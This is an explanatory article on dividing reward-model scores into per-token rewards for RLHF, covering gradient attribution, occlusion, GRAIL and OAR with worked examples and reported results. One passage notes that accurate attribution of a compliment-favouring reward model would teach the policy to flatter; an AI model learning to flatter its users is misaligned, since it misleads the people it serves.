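# Gradient and occlusion attribution of reward model scores as per-token rewards

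## Reward models and the problem of per-token credit

Per-token reward attribution divides the score of a whole response among its tokens, which are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that a language model reads and writes. It is a technique for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which developers reward a language model for the kind of response people prefer. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Training, however, changes the probability of every token in the response, so if a response has 500 tokens, one number has to guide 500 adjustments. Attribution methods, which researchers first built to explain image classifiers, can use the same reward model to give each token its own reward.

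### How a reward model learns from pairs

The training data for a reward model are comparisons: an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives as follows. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and $i$ wins against $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{s_i}$ gives

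$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A network now supplies the scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big),$$

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and grows as the order reverses. A gap of 0 corresponds to an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 to about 73% and a gap of 2 to about 88%.

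Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer maps the network's internal state at the last token to a score. An early token's contribution therefore has to pass through the network's layers to that last position, where it mixes with the contributions of the other tokens.

For OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking counted as a comparison. The training set had about 33,000 prompts. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 73%.

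The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt. A poem with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 2. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains. If annotators never compared poems with code, the data give no basis for comparing their scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns against reading a single score as the probability that the response is good. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by convention, shifting its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

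Saying that a word "contributed 40% of the score" is meaningless, because adding a constant to the score changes the percentage. The difference in score between a response and an altered version of it, under the same prompt, does not depend on the constant. This difference can be interpreted in terms of preferences, at least as long as the altered version is still the kind of text annotators compared.

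### One score, many tokens

Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is the capital of Australia, and how many people live there?" with "The capital is Canberra. About five million people live there." The first sentence is right, but the second is wrong by a factor of ten, since Canberra has roughly half a million people. The reward model gives the response a score of 1.0 (all scores in this example are invented).

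The language model in training, called the policy, wrote this response one token at a time. Reinforcement learning updates it along the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the policy gave to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $A_t$ is that token's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that place, a negative one less likely. The algorithms differ in how they get from the score to $A_t$.

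Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, puts the whole score on the last token. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the reward at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} s(x,y) - \beta k_t & t = T\\ -\beta k_t & t < T \end{cases} \qquad k_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

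The term $k_t$ penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty; neither measures quality. PPO spreads the score back to earlier tokens by training a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is its own reward plus the change in the critic's prediction when that token is added.

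Ignoring the drift penalty, the critic in the example might predict 1.6 after the first sentence. If it has learned something about Australian cities, its prediction might fall to 1.0 at "five", giving that token an advantage of −0.6. If it has not, its prediction stays at 1.6 until the end, the actual score is 1.0, and the token that ends the response gets the −0.6. So PPO can distinguish between tokens only as well as the critic can. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) observes that a reward on the last token alone may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The critic also has to be about as large as the policy, which Shen and colleagues say roughly doubles memory and compute.

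Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), scores each one, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\text{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}.$$

Comparing responses to the same prompt suits a reward model whose scores are meaningful only within a prompt, but it gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$. Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0, and the Canberra response is the one that scored 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so every token of the Canberra response gets +0.45, and the policy becomes more likely to write the incorrect "five million". If the other three had scored 3.0, 2.0 and 2.0, the advantage would have been −1.41, and the policy would have become less likely to write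 the correct "Canberra".

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that when the only reward comes at the end of a response, GRPO distinguishes good responses from bad ones but gives every token within a response the same credit. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and found that the gradients of a group spanned only about two effective directions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses. They hypothesize that uniform credit partly explains this, though larger groups still learned faster.

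Their description of uniform credit as a "failure" is a little strong. Giving every token the full return of its response yields the correct policy gradient on average, as the derivation in Shen and colleagues shows. Over enough samples, "five million" appears more often in low-scoring responses than in high-scoring ones, so it becomes less likely, while harmless filler is pushed up and down about equally. GRPO departs from this somewhat because it divides by the standard deviation and limits large updates. Uniform credit also makes the gradient noisier, so training needs more samples. Better per-token credit can therefore mainly make learning faster and steadier. It also adds a risk, because token rewards that are systematically wrong can steer the policy away from what the response's score rewards.

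Researchers call this the sparse reward problem. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious in reinforcement learning for its rare rewards. One remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step of a response but needs much more detailed human feedback. Chan and colleagues avoided the extra feedback by using the reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens. These weights are already available because the model processes every token to compute the score.

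### From the reward model's input to token rewards

A reward model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a token embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. With the prompt held fixed, the score of a response of $n$ tokens is then a function $s(e_1, \dots, e_n)$ of its token embeddings.

That makes it possible to differentiate the score with respect to the embedding $e_t$. The gradient is a vector of the same length as $e_t$, and each entry gives the rate at which the score changes as the matching entry of $e_t$ changes. The network's weights stay fixed here, unlike in training, where the input is fixed and the gradient shows how to change the weights. Because embeddings come from a lookup table, real tokens occupy isolated points in the embedding space, and a slightly changed embedding usually corresponds to no token.

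An attribution score measures how much one token contributed to the score of the whole response. A token reward is the reward a token receives in training. It is computed from the attribution scores by a conversion that may rescale them, drop their signs or mix them with the original reward on the last token.

Three main methods compute attribution scores without using attention weights. Occlusion replaces or deletes a token and records the change in the reward model's score. Gradient methods reduce the gradient at each token's embedding to a single number. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. The uninformative input is the attribution baseline, which is unrelated to the mean reward that reinforcement learning textbooks also call a baseline.

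All three come from work on classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a class such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would measure its pixel's influence. For a deep network, which is not a weighted sum, they used the gradient at the given image as a local substitute for the weights, which takes one backward pass to compute. They kept only the gradient's magnitude, so their maps show how strongly a pixel affects the score but not in which direction. The maps were good enough to locate objects using a network trained on image labels without marked positions, though the error rate was 46.4% in a contest whose winner, a fully supervised system, reached 29.9%.

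Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and watched how the classifier's output changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball".

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same operation to text, erasing one word at a time from film reviews and measuring the change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment. Some words received negative scores. For example, erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made the model assign a higher likelihood to the correct sentiment. Scoring the Canberra response requires signed values like these, because one sentence deserves credit and the other blame.

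In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) set out two requirements for attribution methods, argued that most known methods broke them, and introduced integrated gradients in response. The first requirement is sensitivity. As *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) paraphrases it, if two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The second requires equal attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues tried their method on image, text and chemistry models.

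### Influence on the score and value to the policy

Gradient and occlusion attribution try to identify which tokens moved the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning requires knowing which tokens the policy should produce more or less often, and the answer can differ greatly.

Suppose that blanking out "Canberra" lowers the score from 1.0 to −2.0. Its influence is then 3.0, probably the largest in the response. Suppose also that after "The capital is", the policy writes "Canberra" 99% of the time, with an average final score of 1.0, and "Sydney" 1% of the time, with a final score of −2.0. The average score from that point is 0.97. Shen and colleagues define a token's advantage as how much better it does than what the policy typically achieves from the same point. The advantage of "Canberra" is therefore 0.03, so the policy has almost nothing left to learn there.

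The opposite case is "About". Deleting it hardly changes the score, so its attribution is near zero. But once the policy has written "About", it has to give a figure. If it usually gets populations wrong, ending the response after the first sentence might have been better, and "About" would then have a clearly negative advantage. The two measures differ because attribution keeps the later tokens fixed, while the advantage averages over everything the policy might have written next.

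The two questions are more closely related at "five". Replacing it with "half a" would raise the score, and if the policy sometimes generates "half a" there, then "five" also does worse than the typical continuation. Influence is a better guide to value when it compares the token with an alternative the policy could plausibly generate.

Chan and colleagues assume that a token more relevant to the reward prediction should get a larger share of the reward. The arithmetic above doesn't guarantee this, but they reported faster and more stable training in three settings, so the assumption can work in practice, at least with attention weights. Rewards assigned this way also inherit the reward model's flaws. If an opening compliment raises the score, an accurate attribution method will credit the compliment, and the policy will learn to flatter.

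## Choosing the score to explain and the tokens to credit

Any attribution method needs a number to explain and a set of tokens to divide it among. The number can come from a reward model, a process reward model, a judge or the policy itself. This choice changes what a token's score means, even when the attribution formula stays the same.

### What the number can be

The most direct score to explain is the reward model's raw output. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) differentiates this score with respect to the response's token embeddings, then divides by the spread of scores in the GRPO group. The resulting token scores combine everything the reward model reacts to, such as accuracy and tone, without showing how much each contributes.

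The reward used in training often has parts besides the reward model score, and the gradient doesn't capture them. Hu and colleagues subtract a penalty from responses shorter than 8 tokens or longer than 1,024. The penalty depends only on length, which doesn't change with the embeddings, so the penalty's gradient is zero. An overlong response gets a lower advantage as a whole, but attribution doesn't show which tokens made it too long.

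With a process reward model, attribution can be limited to a single reasoning step. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the score of one step among the tokens of that step only. If each sentence of the Canberra response counts as a step, the low score of the second sentence is divided among the tokens of "About five million people live there" and does not affect "Canberra". The drawback is that this method cannot attribute a low score to an earlier step. Suppose step 2 of a solution contains an arithmetic slip and step 5 uses the result. If the process reward model gives step 5 a low score, the tokens of step 5 are penalized, although the slip is in step 2.

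Results depend heavily on the quality of the scorer. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three different process reward models and got average accuracies of 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. Switching from the best scorer to the worst removed about two thirds of the gain over GRPO.

For open-ended questions, *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that reads the question, the response and one rubric criterion, and returns true or false. The verdict is a discrete token with no usable gradient, so the score to explain is the log-probability that the judge gave it. Each response token's score measures how much that token made the verdict on that criterion more likely. This is easier to interpret than a general quality score, but its size depends on the judge's confidence,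 because gradients shrink as the judge becomes certain.

If the score being explained is the log-probability of whichever verdict the judge gave, a positive token score means the token helped when the verdict is true and hurt when it is false. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing gradients only for criteria that the judge finds met, and by giving undesirable criteria, such as excessive length, a negative weight. A failed criterion therefore produces no token scores. If the Canberra response failed "gives the correct population", the words "five million" would receive neither credit nor a specific penalty for that criterion.

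In training, they also prompt the judge for the verdict alone, whereas in the final evaluation they prompt it for an explanation before the verdict. When an explanation comes first, part of the response's influence on the verdict passes through the explanation's words, and a gradient computed with those words held fixed misses that part.

In mathematics the reward is often a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This rule has no gradient. Occlusion doesn't help either, because deleting a word from the reasoning leaves the written answer, and therefore the reward, unchanged. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) instead uses the policy's likelihood of the answer it wrote. A token's score then measures how strongly the token affected that likelihood. It contains no information about whether the answer is correct, which has to come from the rule.

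### Which positions get credit

Only tokens that the policy wrote can receive a reward. The backward pass also produces gradients for the prompt, and these can be large because the prompt, such as a question about Australia's capital, largely determines which answers score well. A practitioner should discard the prompt gradients before normalising. If the shares add up to 1 over prompt and response together and the prompt's share is 0.6, the policy's tokens receive only 0.4 of the reward.

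Chat models also wrap each turn in a template, with special tokens that mark who is speaking and where the turn ends. The software inserts most of these tokens, so they get no credit. The token that ends the response is an exception, because the policy generates it to stop. Its attribution score is hard to interpret, since a large score may be only weak evidence that the policy stopped at a good place. Wu and colleagues found that the end-of-turn token works poorly as a neutral substitute for other tokens, and suggest that it is closely tied to the completion of a response, which is what the reward model judges.

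Hu and colleagues therefore keep a weight of 1, as in GRPO, for the end token, tokens of pure whitespace, tokens that combine a full stop with a line break, and tokens without a reliable match in the reward model's input. They divide the remaining weight among words and ordinary punctuation, whose weights also average 1. The model thus continues to learn formatting at the usual rate, and a large gradient on a line break cannot reduce the credit given to the content.

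Some reward models need markers that the policy didn't generate. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes one that scores a response at end markers inserted after each sentence. The method moves each reward to the policy's last token before the marker.

### When the two models split text differently

Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, differ between model families. The simplest solution is to pick a policy and a reward model that share one. Hu and colleagues have to do this because their method compares the chosen token with every other token in the vocabulary. They pair Qwen3-14B with a reward model built on Qwen3, and Llama-3.1-8B with one built on Llama. Positions can still shift when the tokenizer is shared. If the reward model's template puts twelve tokens before the response and the policy's puts nine, every position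 in the response is off by three.

With different tokenizers, scores have to travel through the characters that both models share. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, do this for log-probabilities, and the same arithmetic works for signed attribution scores. The share of scoring-model token $s$ that goes to policy token $t$ is

$$w_{t,s} = \frac{\text{number of characters that } s \text{ and } t \text{ have in common}}{\text{number of characters in } s}.$$

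Suppose the policy generated "Canberra" as the tokens "Can" and "berra", while the reward model's tokenizer splits it into "Canb" and "erra", which get attribution scores of 0.8 and 0.4 (the splits and scores are invented). "Can" contains three of the four characters in "Canb", so it gets three quarters of 0.8, or 0.6. "berra" gets the remaining 0.2 plus all 0.4 from "erra", which also makes 0.6.

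| Policy token | From "Canb" (0.8) | From "erra" (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "berra" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The total stays at 1.2. Gorbett and Shirazi warn against averaging the overlapping scores instead. If the policy had written "Canberra" as a single token, summing would give it 1.2 and averaging would give it 0.6, just because the reward model splits the name in two.

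Splitting a token's score by characters is still a convention, since the first three letters of a four-letter token need not carry three quarters of its influence. It is also less justified for magnitudes, because the length of a sum of vectors is generally smaller than the sum of their lengths. Research on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, offers a more cautious option. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cuts the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary, so "Canberra" becomes one group with a score of 1.2 that is not divided among its parts. *CAST* (2026), also on distillation, explicitly leaves positions without a match unaligned.

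Mismatches can occur even with a shared tokenizer. A policy can generate "Can" + "berra" even though its tokenizer would encode the finished name as one token. If code decodes the response and encodes it again, it then attaches scores to tokens that the policy never chose. *BALTO* (2026), a method that marks false passages in a response, compares the new token IDs with the original ones. If they differ, it decodes the original sequence piece by piece to find which characters belong to which token. This check requires saving the original tokens at generation.

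### GRAIL, step by step

GRAIL (Gradient-Reweighted Advantage) needs no alignment between models because it differentiates the policy itself. For each problem, the policy writes eight solutions, and a rule checks the answers. Each solution's advantage $A$ is computed as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. GRAIL then scales $A$ separately for each token.

The number to explain is the answer loss,

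$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{F}} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t}),$$

where $o_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of positions inside the box in which the model has to put its final answer. One backward pass gives the gradient of this loss at every token embedding $e_t$, and the raw score is

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\rVert_2 .$$

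The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. With a gradient of (2, −1) and an embedding of (1, 2), the products are 2 and −2. The usual gradient times embedding adds them and gets 0, while GRAIL takes the length of the vector of products and gets 2.83. Taking the length keeps the entries from cancelling, but it also discards the sign. A remark that pushed the policy towards its answer can therefore get the same score as one that pushed against it, so in a wrong solution GRAIL may penalize a sound objection as heavily as the error.

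Pala and colleagues found that a few tokens had scores several orders of magnitude above the rest. They therefore take logarithms, $\tilde{s}_t = \log(s_t + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and compute the weight

$$w_t = 1 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{\tilde{s}_t - \text{mean}(\tilde{s})}{\text{std}(\tilde{s})},$$

limited to the range from 0.5 to 5. Take three tokens with raw scores of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Without the logarithm their weights would be 0.60, 0.70 and 1.70, which hardly distinguishes the first two. With it they are 0.5 (after the limit), 1.0 and 1.61.

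The formula goes wrong for some positions, and GRAIL overrides it there:

- Answer tokens often have low scores, though they decide the reward. They get the maximum weight of 5. An ordinary token would need a log score eight standard deviations above the mean to reach that.
- The delimiters around the answer can score highly just because they are next to it. They get a weight of 1, so that training doesn't reward formatting over reasoning.
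- Text after the answer, including the end token, cannot affect an answer that the policy has already written, so its gradient is practically zero. Left alone, it would get a very low weight, and the policy might become less certain about when to stop. It also gets a weight of 1.

The token's advantage is $w_t A$, with $w_t$ treated as a constant during the update. All weights are positive, so only the rule determines whether a solution's tokens become more or less likely.

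GRAIL takes the gradient at the input embeddings because each vector there belongs to only one token. After the first attention layer, the vector at a position also contains information from earlier tokens, so a gradient at that depth credits a mixture of tokens. It also misses any influence that an early token passed to later positions in the layers below. Pala and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B with the gradient taken at four depths. Average accuracy was 58.15% at the input embeddings, 56.01% at the first hidden layer, 55.05% at the middle layer and 53.41% at the penultimate layer. Plain GRPO reached 55.20%, so the weights did not help when the gradient was taken at the middle or penultimate layer.

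### What GRAIL gained

In their main experiment, Pala and colleagues trained five models for 200 steps on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. They then sampled three solutions to each problem in six benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRAIL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.20% | 58.86% | 3.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.72% | 62.04% | 4.32 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 19.27% | 22.88% | 3.61 |
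| OctoThinker-8B | 23.00% | 26.82% | 3.82 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.18% | 50.73% | 2.55 |

Accuracy rose by a mean of 3.60 points and improved in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The share of problems with at least one correct solution out of three rose by 3.05 points. The extra backward pass made training 49% to 60% longer on the four models for which Pala and colleagues give times.

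The headline gain is probably somewhat overstated. For the two Qwen3 models, the table reports the version that scored best of three on these same benchmarks, which applies the weights only to wrong solutions. Weighting all solutions gave 58.15% and 58.79%, gains of 2.95 and 1.07 points, which would lower the five-model mean gain to 2.80 points. More than half of the mean gain also comes from the two smallest benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems. Pala and colleagues report a significance test with a very small p-value, but it compares benchmark scores from finished models. Only one random seed is listed for training, so the test does not measure how much results would differ in a second run.

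Weighting only the correct solutions did worse, with Qwen3-4B falling to 53.33%, below plain GRPO. Pala and colleagues suggest that the signal from errors is more concentrated than the signal from good steps, and report that weights in the middle of wrong solutions were higher on average than in correct ones. Weights were also high at the start and end of the reasoning in both groups, which they attribute to position rather than content. Averages by position cannot show whether the highly weighted tokens were the faulty ones.

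OAR-G, the gradient version of Outcome-grounded Advantage Reshaping, adds random noise to the embeddings, measures how far the distribution over answers shifts, and differentiates that shift. This takes two forward passes, while GRAIL needs one. GRAIL scored 1.47 points higher than OAR-G on Qwen3-4B and 6.29 points higher on Qwen3-8B, where OAR-G's 55.75% was below plain GRPO. Weighting all solutions shrinks GRAIL's leads to 0.76 and 3.04 points. These results favour differentiating the answer loss, though the margin on the smaller model is too small to be strong evidence.

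## Leave-one-token-out occlusion

GRAIL and OAR-G both need gradients. Occlusion needs only the reward model's score, so it also works when the reward model sits behind an interface that returns a single number. The attribution score of token $i$ is the score of the response minus its score with token $i$ replaced:

$$a_i = s(e_1,\dots,e_n) - s(e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},\,e_\varnothing,\,e_{i+1},\dots,e_n),$$

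where $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the replacement token. Wu and colleagues define a token's influence this way. Their replacement is the padding token, which software normally adds to make the texts in a batch equally long. A positive $a_i$ means that the token raised the score, and a negative one that it lowered it. The earlier figure of 3.0 for "Canberra" is a score of this kind.

### Computing the scores

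Leave-one-token-out occlusion scores the original response once. Then, for each position, it replaces the token, scores the altered response under the same prompt, records the difference from the original score, and puts the original token back.

Some versions delete the token instead of replacing it. Deletion shortens the response and moves every later token one position earlier, so the change in score reflects these effects as well as the loss of the token. Replacement keeps the length and all positions the same. However, deletion sometimes leaves a natural sentence, as when it removes "About" from "About five million people live there", while a padding token in the middle of a sentence never looks natural.

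Padding tokens can also cause errors in the software. A program that skips padding automatically hides the position from the model altogether. A program that uses the first padding token to find the end of the response reads the score in the middle of the text. Passing the altered embeddings straight to the network and marking every position as real text avoids both errors.

A 500-token response takes 501 forward passes, one for the original and one for each of the 500 altered copies. A GRPO group of eight such responses takes 4,008. The passes don't depend on each other, so many copies can run in one batch, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

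Caching reduces the computation. In a reward model that reads from left to right, the internal values at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so if token 300 changes, the values for the first 299 tokens remain valid. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reuses stored values in this way to find which passages in a prompt influenced a language model's answer. This saves about half the computation and changes the results only by rounding errors. For the 500 altered copies, caching cuts the number of response positions to process from 250,000 to 125,250.

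Occluding whole spans takes even less computation. If the response has 20 sentences of 25 tokens each, scoring the sentences takes 21 passes, but it doesn't distinguish between the tokens within a sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore work in two rounds, first scoring large passages and then examining the parts of the most influential ones. Occluding each token in two of the 20 sentences would add 50 passes, for a total of 71 instead of the 501 needed to occlude every token in the response. They also use a small model in place of a large one from the same family. In the best case, such shortcuts together made the computation at least 300 times faster.

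Their method removes the low-scoring passages from the text before the second round. A reward model would then have to score a response with most of its content missing, so it is safer to keep the full response and occlude only the tokens of interest.

### Redundancy and interaction

Consider a response of two tokens, A and B, and a reward model that gives 4 points if both are present and 0 otherwise. Replacing either token lowers the score from 4 to 0, so each gets an attribution score of 4. These add up to 8, twice the score of the response. Now suppose that either token alone is enough for the 4 points. Replacing one doesn't change the score because the other is still there, so both get 0.

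| | Both tokens needed | One token enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the full response | 4 | 4 |
| Score without A | 0 | 4 |
| Score without B | 0 | 4 |
| Score without both | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution scores of A and B | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Their sum | 8 | 0 |

The reason is that occlusion removes each token while all the others stay in place. To see what this does in general, split the score into contributions $m(T)$, one for each set of tokens $T$, where $m(T)$ counts only if every token in $T$ is present. Then

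$$a_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T), \qquad \sum_i a_i = \sum_T |T|\, m(T),$$

where $|T|$ is the number of tokens in the set. Occlusion counts the joint contribution of a pair twice and that of three tokens three times. When both tokens are needed, the pair contributes 4, and occlusion counts 8. When one is enough, A and B contribute 4 each, and the pair contributes −4 to correct for the overlap. Occlusion subtracts this correction from both tokens, which leaves them with nothing. Completeness is therefore guaranteed only when tokens contribute independently. Shapley values split each joint contribution equally and give both tokens 2 in either case.

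Redundancy is common in ordinary responses. If the Canberra response ended with "So the capital is Canberra", replacing either mention of Canberra might barely change the score, and the policy would get little credit for the correct answer. Scoring whole sentences first doesn't help, because each sentence looks unimportant while the other remains.

*TrajEvolve* (2026) applies the same test to the actions of an AI agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one successful ten-step run, removing any one of six steps made the task fail. If success counts as 1, occlusion gives each of these steps a score of 1, for a total of 6 from a single success. The other four steps count as redundant, two because the agent could finish the task without them and two because they depended on those two. The label is right for a detour, but it would also apply to two steps that could each do the same necessary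 job.

### Texts the model never saw

An occlusion score also depends on how the model scores damaged text. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical film reviews as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but rates it as negative without the last word. Many words in a positive review will get high occlusion scores just because removing them breaks the grammar, while few words in a negative review will.

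Reward models face the same problem because annotators compare finished responses, not responses with missing tokens. Replacing "five" with padding in the Canberra response might lower the score from 1.0 to 0.8 because the sentence no longer reads properly, which would give "five" +0.2 even though it is the wrong number. Replacing it with "half a" might raise the score to 2.0, which would give "five" −1.0.

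Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the probability to 0.890, a large effect for a comma. Replacing the same comma with the word "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977.

The remedy in both papers is to average over plausible replacements:

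$$a_i = s(y) - \sum_v q(v \mid y_{-i})\; s(y_{i \leftarrow v}).$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the text with a gap at position $i$, $y_{i\leftarrow v}$ is the text with $v$ in the gap, and $q$ is the probability a language model gives to $v$. Both papers use BERT, a model trained to fill gaps from the words on either side. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 replacements per token. Kim and colleagues use every candidate with a probability above 0.00001, and compare log-odds instead of plain scores.

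Averaging can change the results considerably. For the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", Harbecke and Alt found that "forced" mattered a lot under their method and little under the others. Deleting the word leaves a review that is still negative, whereas BERT's replacements for it include "beautiful" and "warm", which make the classification positive. Across three tasks, their scores had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.60 with deletion scores. In tests by Kim and colleagues, neutral words scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them.

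*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reexamined the evidence and found no sign that averaging beats plain deletion. One of Kim and colleagues' main tests had replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions and measured how fast the prediction changed, which favours a method that relies on BERT. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, deletion came first and averaging last. Averaging was also no better than deletion when they removed the top-ranked words from the training data and retrained the classifier.

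Pham and colleagues give two reasons. First, deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 points, so the damage to the text mattered less than expected. Second, averaging gives almost no credit to predictable words. In "hot air balloons", BERT fills in "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the average nearly equals the original score, however important the word is. When the test involved retraining, plausible replacements did improve LIME, which removes about half the words at once.

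This suggests using plain replacement for single tokens and plausible text for longer spans. The evidence applies only partly to reward models, because a classifier's accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, while token rewards depend on every change in the score, including small ones caused by broken grammar.

The lack of credit for predictable words is a flaw in an explanation, but it can be useful in reinforcement learning. Suppose the replacements for "Canberra" come from the policy's own next-token probabilities, which in the earlier example were 99% for "Canberra" and 1% for "Sydney". The attribution score for "Canberra" then drops from 3.0 to 0.03, which equals its advantage as long as the rest of the response stays the same. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) describes COMA, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm for teams of agents that uses this kind of average. It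 isolates each agent's contribution by averaging over the actions that agent could have taken instead.

Later methods try to avoid BERT or replacement tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each prompt token affects the probability of a response, using Bayes' rule to obtain the probabilities of possible replacements from the language model itself. *Noiser* (2025) adds small, bounded noise to the embeddings, which is meant to keep the input close to the text the model was trained on. Both methods explain a language model's output rather than a reward model's score.

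### OAR: occlusion during training

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used occlusion in GRPO training. Its method, OAR, has a perturbation version, OAR-P, and the gradient version already mentioned, OAR-G. A rule, rather than a reward model, checks the final answer, and OAR measures how much each token affects the policy's own prediction of that answer.

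OAR-P replaces one token of the solution with padding and lets the policy predict the answer again, with the rest of the solution unchanged. The token's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions,

$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\big) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P^{(t)}(v)},$$

where $P$ is the policy's probability distribution at the answer and $P^{(t)}$ is the same distribution after the replacement. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. It shows how much a token matters but not whether it helped. As in GRAIL, only the rule decides whether the solution's tokens become more or less likely. OAR takes the logarithm of $1 + I_t$, rescales the results to between 0 and 1 within each solution, and gives high-scoring tokens a larger share of an unchanged total advantage.

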